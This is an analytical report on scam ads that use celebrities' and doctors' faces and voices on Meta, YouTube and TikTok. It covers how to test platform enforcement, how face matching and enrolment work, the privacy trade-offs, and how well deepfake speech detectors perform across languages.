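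A fair test would follow individual scam ads from the day they appear. It would pair each ad showing a locally famous face with one showing an internationally famous face, matched for product, target country, format and launch week. Ideally, the pages running the two ads would also be about the same age. Researchers should decide which faces are local before they know what happened to the ads, for example by asking people in several countries whether they recognise each face.

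They would then check every ad daily and record its status and reach. These records would help explain why an ad disappeared when Meta's notice gives no reason. If an ad vanished while its reach was still growing, Meta probably removed it, whereas an ad that had stopped gaining viewers days earlier had probably used up its budget.

Comparing ads that use local and internationally known faces within Hungary would show whether local fame matters, but not whether language does. To test language, researchers would run the same comparison in Germany. If ads with local faces stay online longer by the same margin in both countries, the problem is that those faces are little known abroad. If the margin is wider in Hungary, language or some other national difference must add to the problem.

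The library contains only ads that passed Meta's review, and this can reverse the result. Suppose scammers submit 1,000 ads of each kind, and Meta's face matching blocks most of those with international faces before they run.

| | International face | Local face |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Blocked before running | 800 | 0 |
| Published | 200 | 1,000 |
| Removed later | 150 (75%) | 900 (90%) |
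| Never removed | 50 | 100 |

Five times as many ads with local faces ran, and twice as many were never removed. An investigator who sees only the published ads would still conclude that local faces are better protected, because Meta removed 90 per cent of the ads that used them. The 200 ads that got past face matching may also have been unusually well disguised, which would make them harder to remove later.

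Only Meta knows how many ads it blocks, but outsiders could test its ad review. With the consent of a Hungarian presenter and an internationally known one, they could submit matched fake endorsements. They would schedule the ads for a later date and cancel them once Meta had decided, so that no user saw them. AI Forensics has done a simpler paired test. It took pornographic images that Meta had accepted in ads and uploaded them as ordinary posts, which Meta removed automatically. Because the images were identical, the difference had to come from how Meta treats ads.

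### How many ads the test needs

Suppose Meta removes 90 per cent of scam ads with international faces and 75 per cent of those with local faces. The second group then has two and a half times as many survivors. The usual formula for the number of ads needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two removal rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap when there is none to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by luck. With removal rates of 0.90 and 0.75, the calculation is

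n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 97

so about 100 ads per group would be enough. A smaller gap needs many more. To distinguish 90 per cent from 85 per cent takes 682 ads per group.

Comparing the gap in Hungary with the gap in Germany also takes more ads, because there are now four groups and each adds random variation. If the removal rates are 90 per cent for one kind of face and 75 per cent for the other in Hungary, and 90 per cent for both in Germany, the test needs about 160 ads in each group, or 640 in total.

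All of this assumes that the ads are independent, meaning that removing one doesn't change the chance that another is removed. Scam ads are rarely independent because they come in batches. When Facebook disables a page, every ad on it goes down at once, and Reset Tech found 60,793 ads that were removed this way. A hundred ads from one page might therefore reflect a single decision by Meta.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of ads in a batch, and ρ (rho) measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. The pages in Reset Tech's collection averaged about 16 ads each, which gives these numbers for the simple comparison of 90 and 75 per cent.

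| ρ | Design effect | Ads needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 243 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 534 |
| 1 | 16 | 1,552 |

The value of ρ is unknown but probably well below 1 for ads on different pages. All About Cookies describes 86 nearly identical ads from the Medicare study, all using the same video. Meta removed 48 and left 38 running, so even nearly identical ads can have different outcomes. Researchers could estimate ρ from a pilot study before deciding how many ads to collect.

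Taking a few ads from each of many campaigns is more efficient. With ρ at 0.3, three ads from each campaign give a design effect of 1.6, and the test needs about 155 ads per group from 52 campaigns. Researchers can identify ads from the same campaign by looking for shared text, videos or web domains, or for pages whose names follow the same pattern.

A small market may not have that many separate campaigns. If ten operators placed all of Hungary's 43,846 ads, collecting thousands more from the same ten would add little information. The most useful campaigns would then be those that show Hungarians both a local presenter and a Hollywood actor selling the same product. Whatever makes Meta quick or slow to act against a campaign should affect both versions, so comparing them removes much of the batch problem.

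## Face matching against lists of public figures

A scam campaign may use the faces of both a Hungarian presenter and a Hollywood actor. Face matching does not depend on language, so in principle Meta could protect both equally well. In practice, protection depends on which public figures Meta includes on its list and which ads it compares with that list.

### How software matches a face

Face-matching software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called a template or an embedding. Engineers train a neural network on photographs of many people until two pictures of the same person produce similar numbers and pictures of different people don't. The network can then compare faces that weren't in its training photographs, so enrolling someone takes a photograph or two and no further training.

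To compare two faces, the software calculates the distance between their templates. A common measure is

d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

where a and b are the two templates and n is usually in the hundreds. For a toy example with three numbers, suppose a surgeon's stored template is (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) and a face in an ad gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.4). The distance is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0), or about 0.14. A stranger whose template is (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) is 0.85 away from the surgeon. With a threshold of 0.5, the software matches the face in the ad to the surgeon and rejects the stranger.

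A looser matching threshold catches more blurred or badly made fakes, but also flags more lookalikes. Scammers often change only the mouth in real footage, which leaves most of the face intact and should make it easy to match. Parts of the Slovenian arthritis ad would be harder to match, because Erik Brecelj's segment switched to a blurry screen.

Wrong matches become more likely as the list grows. Suppose the software confuses two different people once in a million comparisons. A stranger's face then has about a 5 per cent chance of matching somebody on a list of 50,000, and a 39 per cent chance on a list of 500,000 (1 minus 0.999999 to the power of 500,000). To reduce wrong matches, a platform can tighten the threshold, which misses more fakes, or compare each face with fewer people. An ad that names Brecelj needs only one comparison, with Brecelj's face, and an ad shown only in Slovenia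 could be checked against people known there.

### When Meta compares faces

Meta compares faces only in ads that its automated review has flagged as suspicious. The review checks the text, images and video of every ad using classifiers, which are programs trained to identify ads that break the rules. Software does most of the face comparisons, but sometimes a person examines the images instead, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*.

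Checking only suspicious ads reduces the number of face comparisons. If 2 per cent of a million ads look suspicious, the software checks 20,000, so it has far fewer chances to mistake a model in an honest ad for a film star.

However, it also means that the defence depends partly on language. A classifier that works better in English than in Hungarian may never flag the Hungarian ad, in which case being on the list does not protect the presenter. Meta also does not explain how its systems identify ads that may contain a public figure before comparing faces. A name in the text would be one clue, but many video ads have no such text. If the classifiers have learned to recognise the celebrities scammers use most, they will be least useful for someone like a surgeon who is being impersonated for the first time.

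Scammers can cloak an ad in any language, which means showing the platform's reviewers a harmless page and customers the real one. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* reports that cloaking has at times hindered Meta's review and that Meta has become better at detecting it.

### Who gets onto Meta's list

Meta began a face-matching trial with about 50,000 public figures in October 2024, according to Reuters' *Facebook owner Meta restarts facial recognition tech in 'celeb-bait' crackdown* (2024). It enrolled them automatically, notified them and let them opt out. By September 2025 the list had nearly 500,000 people, and in February 2026 Meta put it at "more than 500,000", Engadget reported. The list grew almost tenfold in the first 11 months and seems to have grown little in the next five, although the rounded figures could hide some growth.

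The trial left out large jurisdictions where Meta had no regulatory clearance, including Britain, according to a version of the Reuters story on MyJoyOnline. Meta extended the protection to the UK and the EU in March 2025, but public figures there receive a notification in the app and have to opt in. Face matching against celeb-bait ads did not reach South Korea until after September 2025.

The difference between opt-in and opt-out matters most for public figures who rarely open Facebook. If they miss the notification, Meta still protects them in opt-out countries, but not in Slovenia or Ireland, where they must opt in. This divides markets by law rather than language, and Britain falls in the same group as Slovenia. Landi's *Meta uses facial recognition to spot scam celebrity ads* mentions Naga Munchetty, a BBC presenter who found deepfake images of herself in scam ads. She works in English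 for one of the world's best-known broadcasters, yet British presenters had no face matching on Facebook until the month that story appeared.

Meta offers the protection to "public figures and high profile individuals" without defining either. In 2024 it said it would notify people already affected by celeb-bait, so a surgeon might qualify after a scam ad first uses her face. But Meta doesn't describe how to apply, so a surgeon who never receives a notification has no obvious way to enrol.

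Face matching also requires photographs of the person on Facebook or Instagram. Meta makes its templates from current and past profile pictures and other photos that people have uploaded, and recommends having at least one picture of the person alone. If a doctor's only photograph is on the hospital's website, Meta has nothing to compare. The administrator of a Facebook page can manage the setting for that page.

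If the half a million places on Meta's list were spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people, Slovenia would get about 125. Politicians, athletes, singers and television presenters could easily fill those, leaving none for surgeons. The real distribution may be very different, and Meta has not broken down its total by country or profession.

Far fewer people may need protection than are locally famous. Adding all 350 public figures named in Reset Tech's health ads would lengthen Meta's list by less than 0.1 per cent.

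Those 350 people are also a good sample for measuring enrolment. An investigator could ask each whether Meta had notified them, whether they had opted in, and whether this happened before or after the first scam ad. If 100 people chosen at random answered and 20 were enrolled, the true share would probably be between 12 and 28 per cent. Comparing German doctors with Hungarian doctors, and German entertainers with Hungarian ones, would show whether Meta's list favours large markets or just famous people.

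### What Meta's results leave out

Meta reported in a September 2025 update to *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* that face recognition more than doubled the volume of celeb-bait ads it could detect and remove in testing. If the test compared similar sets of ads with and without face matching, the older methods must have caught less than half of the scams, because otherwise the number could not have more than doubled. But the share caught could have risen from 5 to 11 per cent or from 45 to 95 per cent, which would leave users with very different levels of protection.

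Meta also says that user reports of celeb-bait ads, as a share of all ad impressions (the number of times ads are shown), fell by 22 per cent worldwide in the first half of 2025. Meta had introduced several measures against celeb-bait by then, so face matching may account for only part of the fall. Users also report only the scams they recognise, so reports would fall if the fakes became more convincing. The share would also fall if Meta showed more ads while the number of scams stayed the same.

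A worldwide average is weak evidence about small markets. If 80 per cent of reports come from large markets and fall there by 30 per cent, while reports from everywhere else rise by 10 per cent, the total still falls by 22 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.78). Meta could settle this by publishing the rate for each country.

In preliminary findings of December 2026, which Meta rejects, the European Commission said that the risk from scam ads had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessments, and that Meta had not properly assessed ads that use AI to impersonate public figures. The Commission gave investment scams as its example, and its summary does not single out face matching or compare countries.

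Worldwide fame is not enough to keep someone out of scams. Bell (2026), in *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam*, found fake promotions featuring MrBeast, one of the most popular YouTubers, across Threads, another Meta platform. Spam posts are not ads, so a check that Meta applies to ads might not cover them. That gap would expose a Hungarian presenter just as much as MrBeast.

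### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube's likeness detection system requires people to enrol themselves and review the matches, whereas Meta chooses whom to protect and acts on matches itself.

To enrol with YouTube, a person must be over 18 and own or manage a channel. They submit a government ID and a short selfie video, and verification can take five days. YouTube builds a template from the selfie video and the person's own uploads, then compares it once with each new video on the platform. The person sees possible matches in a queue and can ask YouTube to remove them.

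*Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that YouTube first offered the tool to well-known creators and in October 2025 began extending it to members of the programme through which it pays creators. In March 2026 YouTube added a pilot for officials, political candidates and journalists, which it announced in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that YouTube would not say who was taking part, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pilot included anyone like Erika Žnidaršič.

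Since April 2026, celebrities and entertainers have not needed a YouTube channel to use the company's likeness detection tool, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May, YouTube announced that it would open the tool to almost every adult user, according to Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026). Even a little-known hospital doctor can therefore enrol by opening a channel, if she lives in a country where YouTube offers the tool. Some countries still don't have it, so an investigator should check each market separately.

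The rules would also let a hospital help its doctors. Each doctor has to verify her own identity, but anyone with an editor's role on a channel can review matches for its enrolled owners and managers. UZ Gent, for example, could make Piet Hoebeke a manager of its channel and have the press office review his matches.

A YouTube reviewer does not need to recognise Hoebeke either. When someone requests removal, YouTube may show the reviewer a still from that person's selfie video. This deals with one suspected weakness in small markets, that reviewers don't know local faces, but the reviewer still has to judge what is said in the reported video.

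The tool is less convenient for newsreaders because it also finds genuine footage, which YouTube will not remove on privacy grounds. If other channels copy a presenter's bulletins every day, her queue could contain hundreds of real clips and one fake. She can sort by views, but a new scam video may not have many yet.

Self-enrolment also tends to come too late. Many doctors will hear of the tool only after a patient shows them a fake. YouTube does not search videos uploaded before a person enrolled, so the doctor has to report that first fake by hand. Later ones should appear in her queue, but a scammer may have spent the whole advertising budget before she looks.

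Since August 2026, a match can lead to a likeness claim as well as a complaint, and a claim can block a video completely, as Rijo explains. YouTube is also adding voice matching. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, reported the addition in September, although Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, describes it as still to come.

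TikTok's version is newer and narrower. In a test with some US creators, the company Jumio checked each creator's ID and a live selfie (Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes*). TikTok announced a gradual worldwide launch on 20 November 2026 for politicians and accounts with many followers (CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026)). The tool alerts users to suspicious videos and accounts, which they can report to TikTok's security staff (Kitson (2026), *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*).

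David Taylor-Robinson, the Liverpool professor in the menopause video, would not qualify because he had no TikTok account. A minimum follower count also favours large languages if TikTok sets the same number everywhere. A presenter known to every Slovenian can have at most about 2 million followers at home, while one known to 5 per cent of Americans could have eight times as many.

| Late 2026 | Meta | YouTube | TikTok |
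|---|---|---|---|
| Can a little-known surgeon join? | Unclear; Meta decides who is eligible | Yes, with a channel, where the tool is available | Probably not |
| What does the software search? | Suspicious ads and accounts | Every new upload | Videos and accounts |
| Who acts on a match? | Meta | The enrolled person, then YouTube | The enrolled person, then TikTok |

### How much fraud can matching reach?

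For Meta's system, a simple model multiplies three shares:

coverage = share of impersonated people enrolled × share of their scam ads that the classifiers suspect × share of those ads in which the software matches the face

The values below are invented, but they show how quickly the losses add up.

| Invented market | Enrolled | Suspected | Matched | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80% | 80% | 95% | 61% |
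| Small | 20% | 60% | 95% | 11% |
| Small, with perfect matching | 20% | 60% | 100% | 12% |
| Small, with better classifiers | 20% | 80% | 95% | 15% |
| Small, with more people enrolled | 80% | 60% | 95% | 46% |

Better face recognition would hardly improve coverage in the small market, which loses the most coverage at enrolment. Raising enrolment there from 20 to 80 per cent would quadruple coverage. But requiring people to opt in could by itself cut enrolment from 80 to 20 per cent. The low figure would then apply to Britain as well as Slovenia, so "large" and "small" may be the wrong labels for the two markets.

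Coverage is lower than the model suggests if scammers prefer people who are not enrolled. Suppose scammers impersonate ten people in the large market and Meta has enrolled eight of them, but 60 of every 100 scam ads use the other two. Then only 40 per cent of the ads show an enrolled face, and coverage falls from 61 to 30 per cent. An investigator should therefore measure the share of scam ads that show enrolled people, as well as the share of impersonated people who are enrolled.

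The model also uses the same 95 per cent match rate for every country. Face-recognition software can be less accurate for groups that appear rarely in its training data, so the actual rate may be lower in some countries.

Recall can be higher or lower than coverage. Meta can block an ad without recognising anyone in it, for example when its classifiers have already flagged it as a scam with high confidence, so users in the small market have more protection than the 11 per cent coverage suggests. Meta may also match a face and still wrongly decide that the ad is honest.

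Outsiders can estimate enrolment by asking people whom scammers impersonate whether they are enrolled, and they can test matching software on fakes of volunteers. But only Meta knows how many scam ads its classifiers flagged as suspicious, and differences between languages are most likely to arise at that stage.

The model needs different terms for YouTube. The software checks every new upload, whether or not it looks suspicious, but the enrolled person has to notice the match and YouTube has to agree to remove the video. Open enrolment also does little if few people use it. If 5 per cent of impersonated doctors enrol, the software matches 95 per cent of their fakes, and 60 per cent of those come down in time, coverage is about 3 per cent.

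### A match does not show consent

Many presenters and singers advertise real products. If a Slovenian singer agrees to promote a supermarket, the software will match the singer's face as reliably as it would in a scam. Face matching therefore helps Meta rule out ads that show nobody on the list, but it cannot determine whether a person who is on the list agreed to the endorsement.

Suppose a singer appears in 40 genuine ads for a Slovenian supermarket and 60 fake ads. Blocking every face match would stop all 100. Meta also requires evidence of a scam to avoid this, but that evidence may be hard to judge for a reviewer unfamiliar with the Slovenian market or a classifier trained on little data from it. Meta could then block the supermarket's legitimate campaign, or let the fake ads through to avoid blocking a paying customer.

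Asking the public figure in an ad whether they endorsed it would settle most cases. Social Media Today reports that Meta checks with the celebrity's official profile whether an endorsement is real, but Meta's own description of the process doesn't include this step. When public figures enrol, a platform could also ask them which companies they work with and treat their appearance in anyone else's ads as suspect.

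The problem is smaller for doctors. Taipei Veterans General Hospital already tells callers that its doctors do not sell medicine online. If a hospital registered that rule with a platform, a match between one of its surgeons and an ad for eye drops would itself be strong evidence of fraud. The platform would only need to exempt the hospital's own ads, such as those recruiting nurses. Once local professionals are on the list, they may therefore be easier to protect than film stars.

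YouTube handles consent through appeals. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can challenge a claim: the uploader has documented permission, the video is parody or in the public interest, the footage was not altered with AI, or the person does not appear in the video. A likeness claim does not add a strike against the channel. YouTube has not said how long reviews take or how often disputes succeed, so a small advertiser whose genuine campaign is blocked cannot know whether YouTube will decide an appeal before the campaign ends.

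### Extending the list to ordinary professionals

Face matching is easier to extend to small languages than speech detection. A speech detector may need many hours of Slovene recordings to work in Slovene, but adding a Slovenian surgeon to a face list takes one photograph and is no more work than adding an American. One enrolment also covers every product that scammers use her face to sell, in every language. If Slovenian doctors are missing from the list, Meta could add them without new research.

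Enrolling locally trusted figures, such as surgeons, would mean storing biometric data about people who never sought fame. Unlike a film star, a surgeon may not expect strangers to recognise her. If her face template leaked, she could not change her face as she could a password, and anyone who obtained the template could search for her in other photographs, such as pictures of a protest or a school event.

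Meta's history makes some people reluctant to trust it with this data. It shut down face recognition on Facebook in 2021 after users and regulators objected, and paid billions in settlements over its earlier use of the technology, according to Social Media Today. In June 2026, *Wired* found inactive face recognition code in Meta's AI app, which Meta removed soon after (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta walks back facial recognition in Meta AI app*). The code had no known connection with celeb-bait, but it won't have reassured people who fear that a company will find new uses for a list of faces.

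Meta says it uses the templates only to detect scams. It replaces each one every 12 months and deletes it if the person withdraws or removes the photos used to make it. It deletes the facial data from an ad immediately after the comparison. YouTube keeps the selfie video, legal name and template for up to three years after the person last signed in, unless they turn the feature off. Creators dislike having to provide government ID, according to TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool*, and doctors may dislike it too.

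Face matching also affects people who never enrolled. To find enrolled faces, YouTube has to scan everyone in a new video, including children, though it discards the data for anyone who does not match. Meta scans fewer bystanders because it checks only content that its classifiers flag as suspicious. If it scanned every ad, a Hungarian scam that the classifiers missed would still be checked for faces, but Meta would have to scan many more faces.

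The doctors who most need adding to the list may also be the ones whose photographs are most intrusive to collect. Meta already holds photographs of people with Facebook profiles, but to protect a surgeon without one, it would have to get her picture from somewhere else, ideally with her agreement. Hospitals could ask their senior staff for permission and send Meta photographs of those who agree. This would reach more of them than a notification in an app they don't use.

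A more limited approach would invite only doctors whom scammers have already impersonated. It would keep most of the profession off the list, but the first campaign against each doctor would always get through. Enrolling Jin-Shing Chen, the Taiwanese surgeon, after the first campaign could have helped against the dozen or so that followed. The approach would do nothing against the joint-pain network that Driver found if that network never uses the same surgeon twice.

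## Detecting synthetic speech and video across languages

If the joint-pain network uses a new surgeon in every campaign, face matching will never catch it, but a detector that looks for signs of synthesis might. Such a detector needs no list of faces or voices, so it should protect a surgeon in Ljubljana as easily as a film star. However, it may work less well on Slovene than on English. Most public tests cover speech, where language is also most likely to matter.

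### From a recording to a decision

Most current detectors of synthetic speech start with a pretrained speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0, WavLM or Whisper. Its developers trained it on a very large amount of speech for another task, such as filling in hidden stretches of a recording or transcribing it. The model turns each short slice of a recording into a list of numbers describing its sound. Averaging these lists gives a single list for the whole clip, called a representation.

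A smaller program, the classifier, then turns the representation into a score. Researchers train it on clips that they have labelled genuine or fake. The simplest kind of classifier uses a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x values are the numbers in the representation. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until fakes tend to score high and genuine clips low. More elaborate classifiers, such as the widely used AASIST, also detect patterns across time and pitch. AASIST can work directly on the sound wave without a pretrained model. A clip counts as fake if it scores above the platform's threshold.

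The score can depend on the speaker's language because the representation also contains information about that language. Suppose the training data include Slovene only as genuine speech. Training will then lower the score of anything that sounds Slovene, and the detector will miss Slovene fakes. If the data include Slovene only as fakes, the detector will flag genuine Slovene speakers. Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues (2025), in *XMAD-Bench*, warn that this can happen with MLAAD, a popular collection of fakes in dozens of languages, because it contains no genuine speech and researchers have to find that elsewhere. Even a detector trained only on English can flag genuine Slovene speech if a normal Slovene consonant cluster resembles a synthesis flaw.

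Some detectors rely on cues other than speech. In *Segmented vs. Contextual Phoneme Encoding for Cross-Language Audio Deepfake Detection*, Nallaguntla, Fursule and colleagues (2026) built a detector that examined each speech sound in isolation, and found that it depended heavily on the silences. Without them, its equal error rate (EER) rose from 12 to 36 per cent. The EER of a version that processed the whole utterance before dividing it into sounds rose only from 4 to 6 per cent. A scammer who trims the pauses from a video, or puts music under them, might defeat the first version in any language.

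### One error rate, several thresholds

Suppose a detector scores 100 fake and 100 genuine English clips from 0 to 100, with higher scores for clips that seem more likely to be fake. These invented results show what happens at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Fakes missed | Genuine clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 20 |
| 50 | 5 | 11 |
| 60 | 8 | 8 |
| 70 | 15 | 3 |

The equal error rate (EER) is 8 per cent, because at a threshold of 60 the detector misses 8 per cent of the fakes and flags 8 per cent of the genuine clips as fake.

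Suppose that Slovene clips, both genuine and fake, score 20 points higher than comparable English ones. With a threshold of 80, the detector would work as well in Slovene as in English. If the platform keeps the English threshold of 60, the detector misses only two Slovene fakes but flags 20 genuine Slovene clips (top row). In a language whose clips score 10 points lower than English ones, the detector misses 15 fakes and flags three genuine clips at the same threshold.

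The EER is 8 per cent in all three languages, so a researcher who reported only that figure would miss that speakers of the second language would get more scams and Slovenian advertisers would get more wrongful rejections. To correct these differences, the platform needs labelled genuine and fake clips in each language, which are scarcest in the languages with the least data.

A threshold can also fail without any change of language. Ciobanu and colleagues trained a Whisper-based detector on Romanian recordings by volunteers and tested it on Romanian speeches in the European Parliament and on fakes made with different software. The EER was only 2.17 per cent, so with a well-placed threshold the detector would have classified about 98 per cent of the clips correctly. With the threshold they used, it classified 76 per cent correctly. Adding faint noise to the clips more than doubled the EER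 but raised accuracy to 81 per cent, presumably because the noise happened to shift the scores so that the threshold was closer to the best cut-off.

### New languages, familiar software

To isolate the effect of language, a test should change only the language. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *SpeechFake*. They generated more than 3 million fakes, and for one experiment they trained detectors only on English and Chinese, then tested them on 46 languages. The same six speech generators produced the training and test fakes, and all the genuine speech came from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings.

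They compared AASIST alone with AASIST attached to XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on many languages. The figures are equal error rates (EERs) after the longer of two training runs.

| Test language | AASIST alone | With XLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| Chinese (in training) | 3.48% | 0.29% |
| Korean | 3.46% | 0.03% |
| French | 9.70% | 0.42% |
| Hindi | 20.25% | 0.98% |
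| 37 languages with less data, combined | 4.93% | 0.23% |

AASIST alone performed clearly worse in some languages than others, but its worst results were in Hindi and French, two of the world's most widely spoken languages. Adding XLS-R nearly eliminated the differences, probably because it had already been trained on speech in many of these languages. Detection could still be poor in one or two of the 37 languages without noticeably changing the combined figure.

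Other tests with unseen languages also found fairly low error rates. Nallaguntla and colleagues trained detectors on German, English and Spanish and tested them on French, Italian, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian. Their best detector, which used the whole utterance, had an equal error rate of 1.59 per cent across the five test languages. With their sound-by-sound detectors, whether Ukrainian was easier or harder than Italian depended on how the software combined the sounds.

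In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Whisper-based detector on English and Chinese and tested it on SpeechFake's multilingual data. They reported equal error rates between 3.91 and 5.65 per cent in Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Korean. Huang and colleagues' detector with XLS-R had equal error rates below 0.5 per cent in the same five languages, so the detector and its training made more difference here than the language.

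Detectors also lose little accuracy when a voice is new to them. Huang and colleagues trained AASIST on fakes of ten voices made with a single generator, and its equal error rate rose only from 0.06 to 0.43 per cent when both the genuine and the fake speakers were new. A detector can therefore work on a local surgeon's cloned voice without any earlier recording of the surgeon.

### Generators, recordings and compression

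*Bridging the SEA Gap* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming result for smaller languages, using a new benchmark in Tamil, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. Its fakes are genuine speech passed through neural codecs, programs that compress sound into a code and rebuild it. Many recent voice generators use them to produce speech. AASIST, trained on English and Chinese codec fakes, had an equal error rate of 6.76 per cent on its own test data and 28.13 per cent on the new benchmark.

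Phukan and colleagues attribute the drop to linguistic differences, but the new benchmark also used different recordings and a different selection of codecs, and AASIST had no multilingual pretrained model. When they added the new data to the training set, AASIST's error on the South-East Asian benchmark was 15.74 per cent, still almost twice its error in English and Chinese. Their own detector had an error of 2.78 per cent, and 3.17 per cent on codecs absent from its training data. Training on the right data clearly helps, but these results do not show whether AASIST had originally lacked the languages, the recordings or the codecs.

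Phukan and colleagues also asked five general-purpose audio models, without extra training, whether each clip was real or fake. All five, including one trained specifically for South-East Asian languages, were right less than 10 per cent of the time on the region's clips, perhaps because they labelled nearly every clip real.

Comparing several experiments makes it easier to see what causes the errors. All but the last used a detector built on wav2vec 2.0 or XLS-R.

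| Experiment | New language? | New generator? | New recordings? | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciobanu: five languages to English and Mandarin | Yes | Mostly not | Same collection | 0.01% |
| Huang: English and Chinese to 37 others | Yes | No | Same collection | 0.23% |
| Huang: text-to-speech fakes to vocoder fakes | No | Yes | Same collections | 14.34% |
| Ciobanu: five languages to English and Mandarin | Yes | Mostly | New collections | 11.82% |
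| Ciobanu: English to English | No | Yes | New collection | 28.77% |
| Phukan: English and Chinese to six Asian languages | Yes | Possibly | New collections | 28.13% |

(A vocoder is the part of a speech generator that produces the final sound wave.)

Changing only the language hardly raised the error, while changing the generator raised it a great deal. In Ciobanu and colleagues' tests, a detector trained on English did worse on new English fakes than one trained on five other languages did on new English and Mandarin fakes, perhaps because the five languages came with a wider variety of generators. Their cross-language test measured detection in English and Mandarin, but Slovenia needs a detector that works in a small language after training on large ones.

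Ciobanu and colleagues trained and tested the same detector within each language on new sources, and its equal error rate was 12 per cent in Romanian, 29 per cent in English and 36 per cent in Russian. These results don't show that Romanians are better protected, because the researchers had to use different generators and recordings for each language.

*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which teams trained detectors on fakes from 20 generators and then faced 27 unseen generators and replay conditions. The five best systems caught nearly all the fakes from most generators, but on average only 73 per cent of those from a vocoder called BigVGAN. Playing a fake through a loudspeaker and re-recording it also made it harder to detect, with average recall of 83 and 87 per cent in two such tests.

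The differences were even larger on genuine recordings. On the 3D-Speaker collection, the fifth-placed system wrongly flagged 83 per cent of the genuine clips, and the second-placed system flagged 20 per cent. Detectors could also wrongly flag a regional broadcaster's genuine ads if its microphones or audio processing are unusual, whatever language its presenters speak.

Compression could have a similar effect. Cui and colleagues cite research that found vocoder traces concentrated between 4,000 and 8,000 hertz, and warn that detectors relying on such traces become vulnerable when compression removes them. A clip resampled to 8,000 measurements a second contains nothing above 4,000 hertz. If scammers in one country tend to reuse old clips that several apps have already compressed, detectors may do worse there for reasons unrelated to the language.

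### How much is left for language?

Xie and colleagues' competition is also the broadest test of whether scarce training data in a language leads to worse detection. They compared 58 languages, each with at least 20 genuine and 20 fake test clips. The rank correlation between a language's number of training and development clips and the average score of the five best systems was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

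The score was macro-F1, which combines recall with the share of the detector's verdicts that are correct and gives genuine and fake clips equal weight. The winning system scored 90.15 per cent in languages with fewer than 100 training and development clips and 91.83 per cent in those with at least 1,000. This 1.7-point gap is small compared with the differences between generators.

Language may still matter. The other four systems scored between 3.5 and 7.5 points higher in the high-resource languages. The winner combined three detectors, and a platform that has to check millions of ads might choose a cheaper system, which might have a larger gap between languages. The correlation may also understate the real relationship, because a single mistake among 20 fakes changes recall by five points, and random variation of that size tends to weaken correlations. A language with few clips in the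 competition may also have plenty in the pretrained model's training data, in which case it isn't really scarce.

For *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) filmed 496 consenting people speaking English, German, Italian, French or Spanish, and made fakes of them with 11 video methods and four voice cloners. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher fake score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent.

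No language was consistently the hardest. The best detector, SpeechForensics, scored from 77.5 per cent in Italian to 83.8 per cent in Spanish. Another detector did best in German. A third did best in Italian when trained on one dataset and in English when trained on another. SpeechForensics also scored 81.1 per cent for white people and 74.7 per cent for everyone else, and the gap of about six points between its best and worst languages was no larger than that. A comparison of countries could therefore mistake a difference between racial groups for a difference between languages, or the reverse.

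BabelFake's five languages all have tens of millions of speakers and are all Germanic or Romance, so it provides little evidence about Hungarian or Slovene. The clearest weakness in its results is that detectors that compare sound with lip movements did much worse when the video was fake but the voice was real. With the lip-sync program LatentSync, average AUC across these detectors fell from 73 per cent with a cloned voice to 59 per cent with a genuine one. A scammer might get the same advantage by hiring a human impersonator to read the script.

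### A threshold from English in 66 languages

AUC and EER do not depend on a fixed threshold, but a platform's decisions do. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, tested what happens when a threshold set in one language is used in others. They generated 2,732 hours of fake speech in 66 languages with 24 open-source programs. They classed 45 of the languages as low-resource because Common Voice had less than 100 hours of scripted speech in each. For each of 11 public detectors, they found the EER threshold on six existing collections, five in English and one in Chinese, and used it for every language.

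The share of fakes caught varied enormously. These are the results for four of the detectors.

| Detector | English | Hungarian | Slovenian | Danish | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aasist3 | 93% | 95% | 100% | 100% | under 1% |
| df_arena_1b | 87% | 66% | 17% | 7% | 29% |
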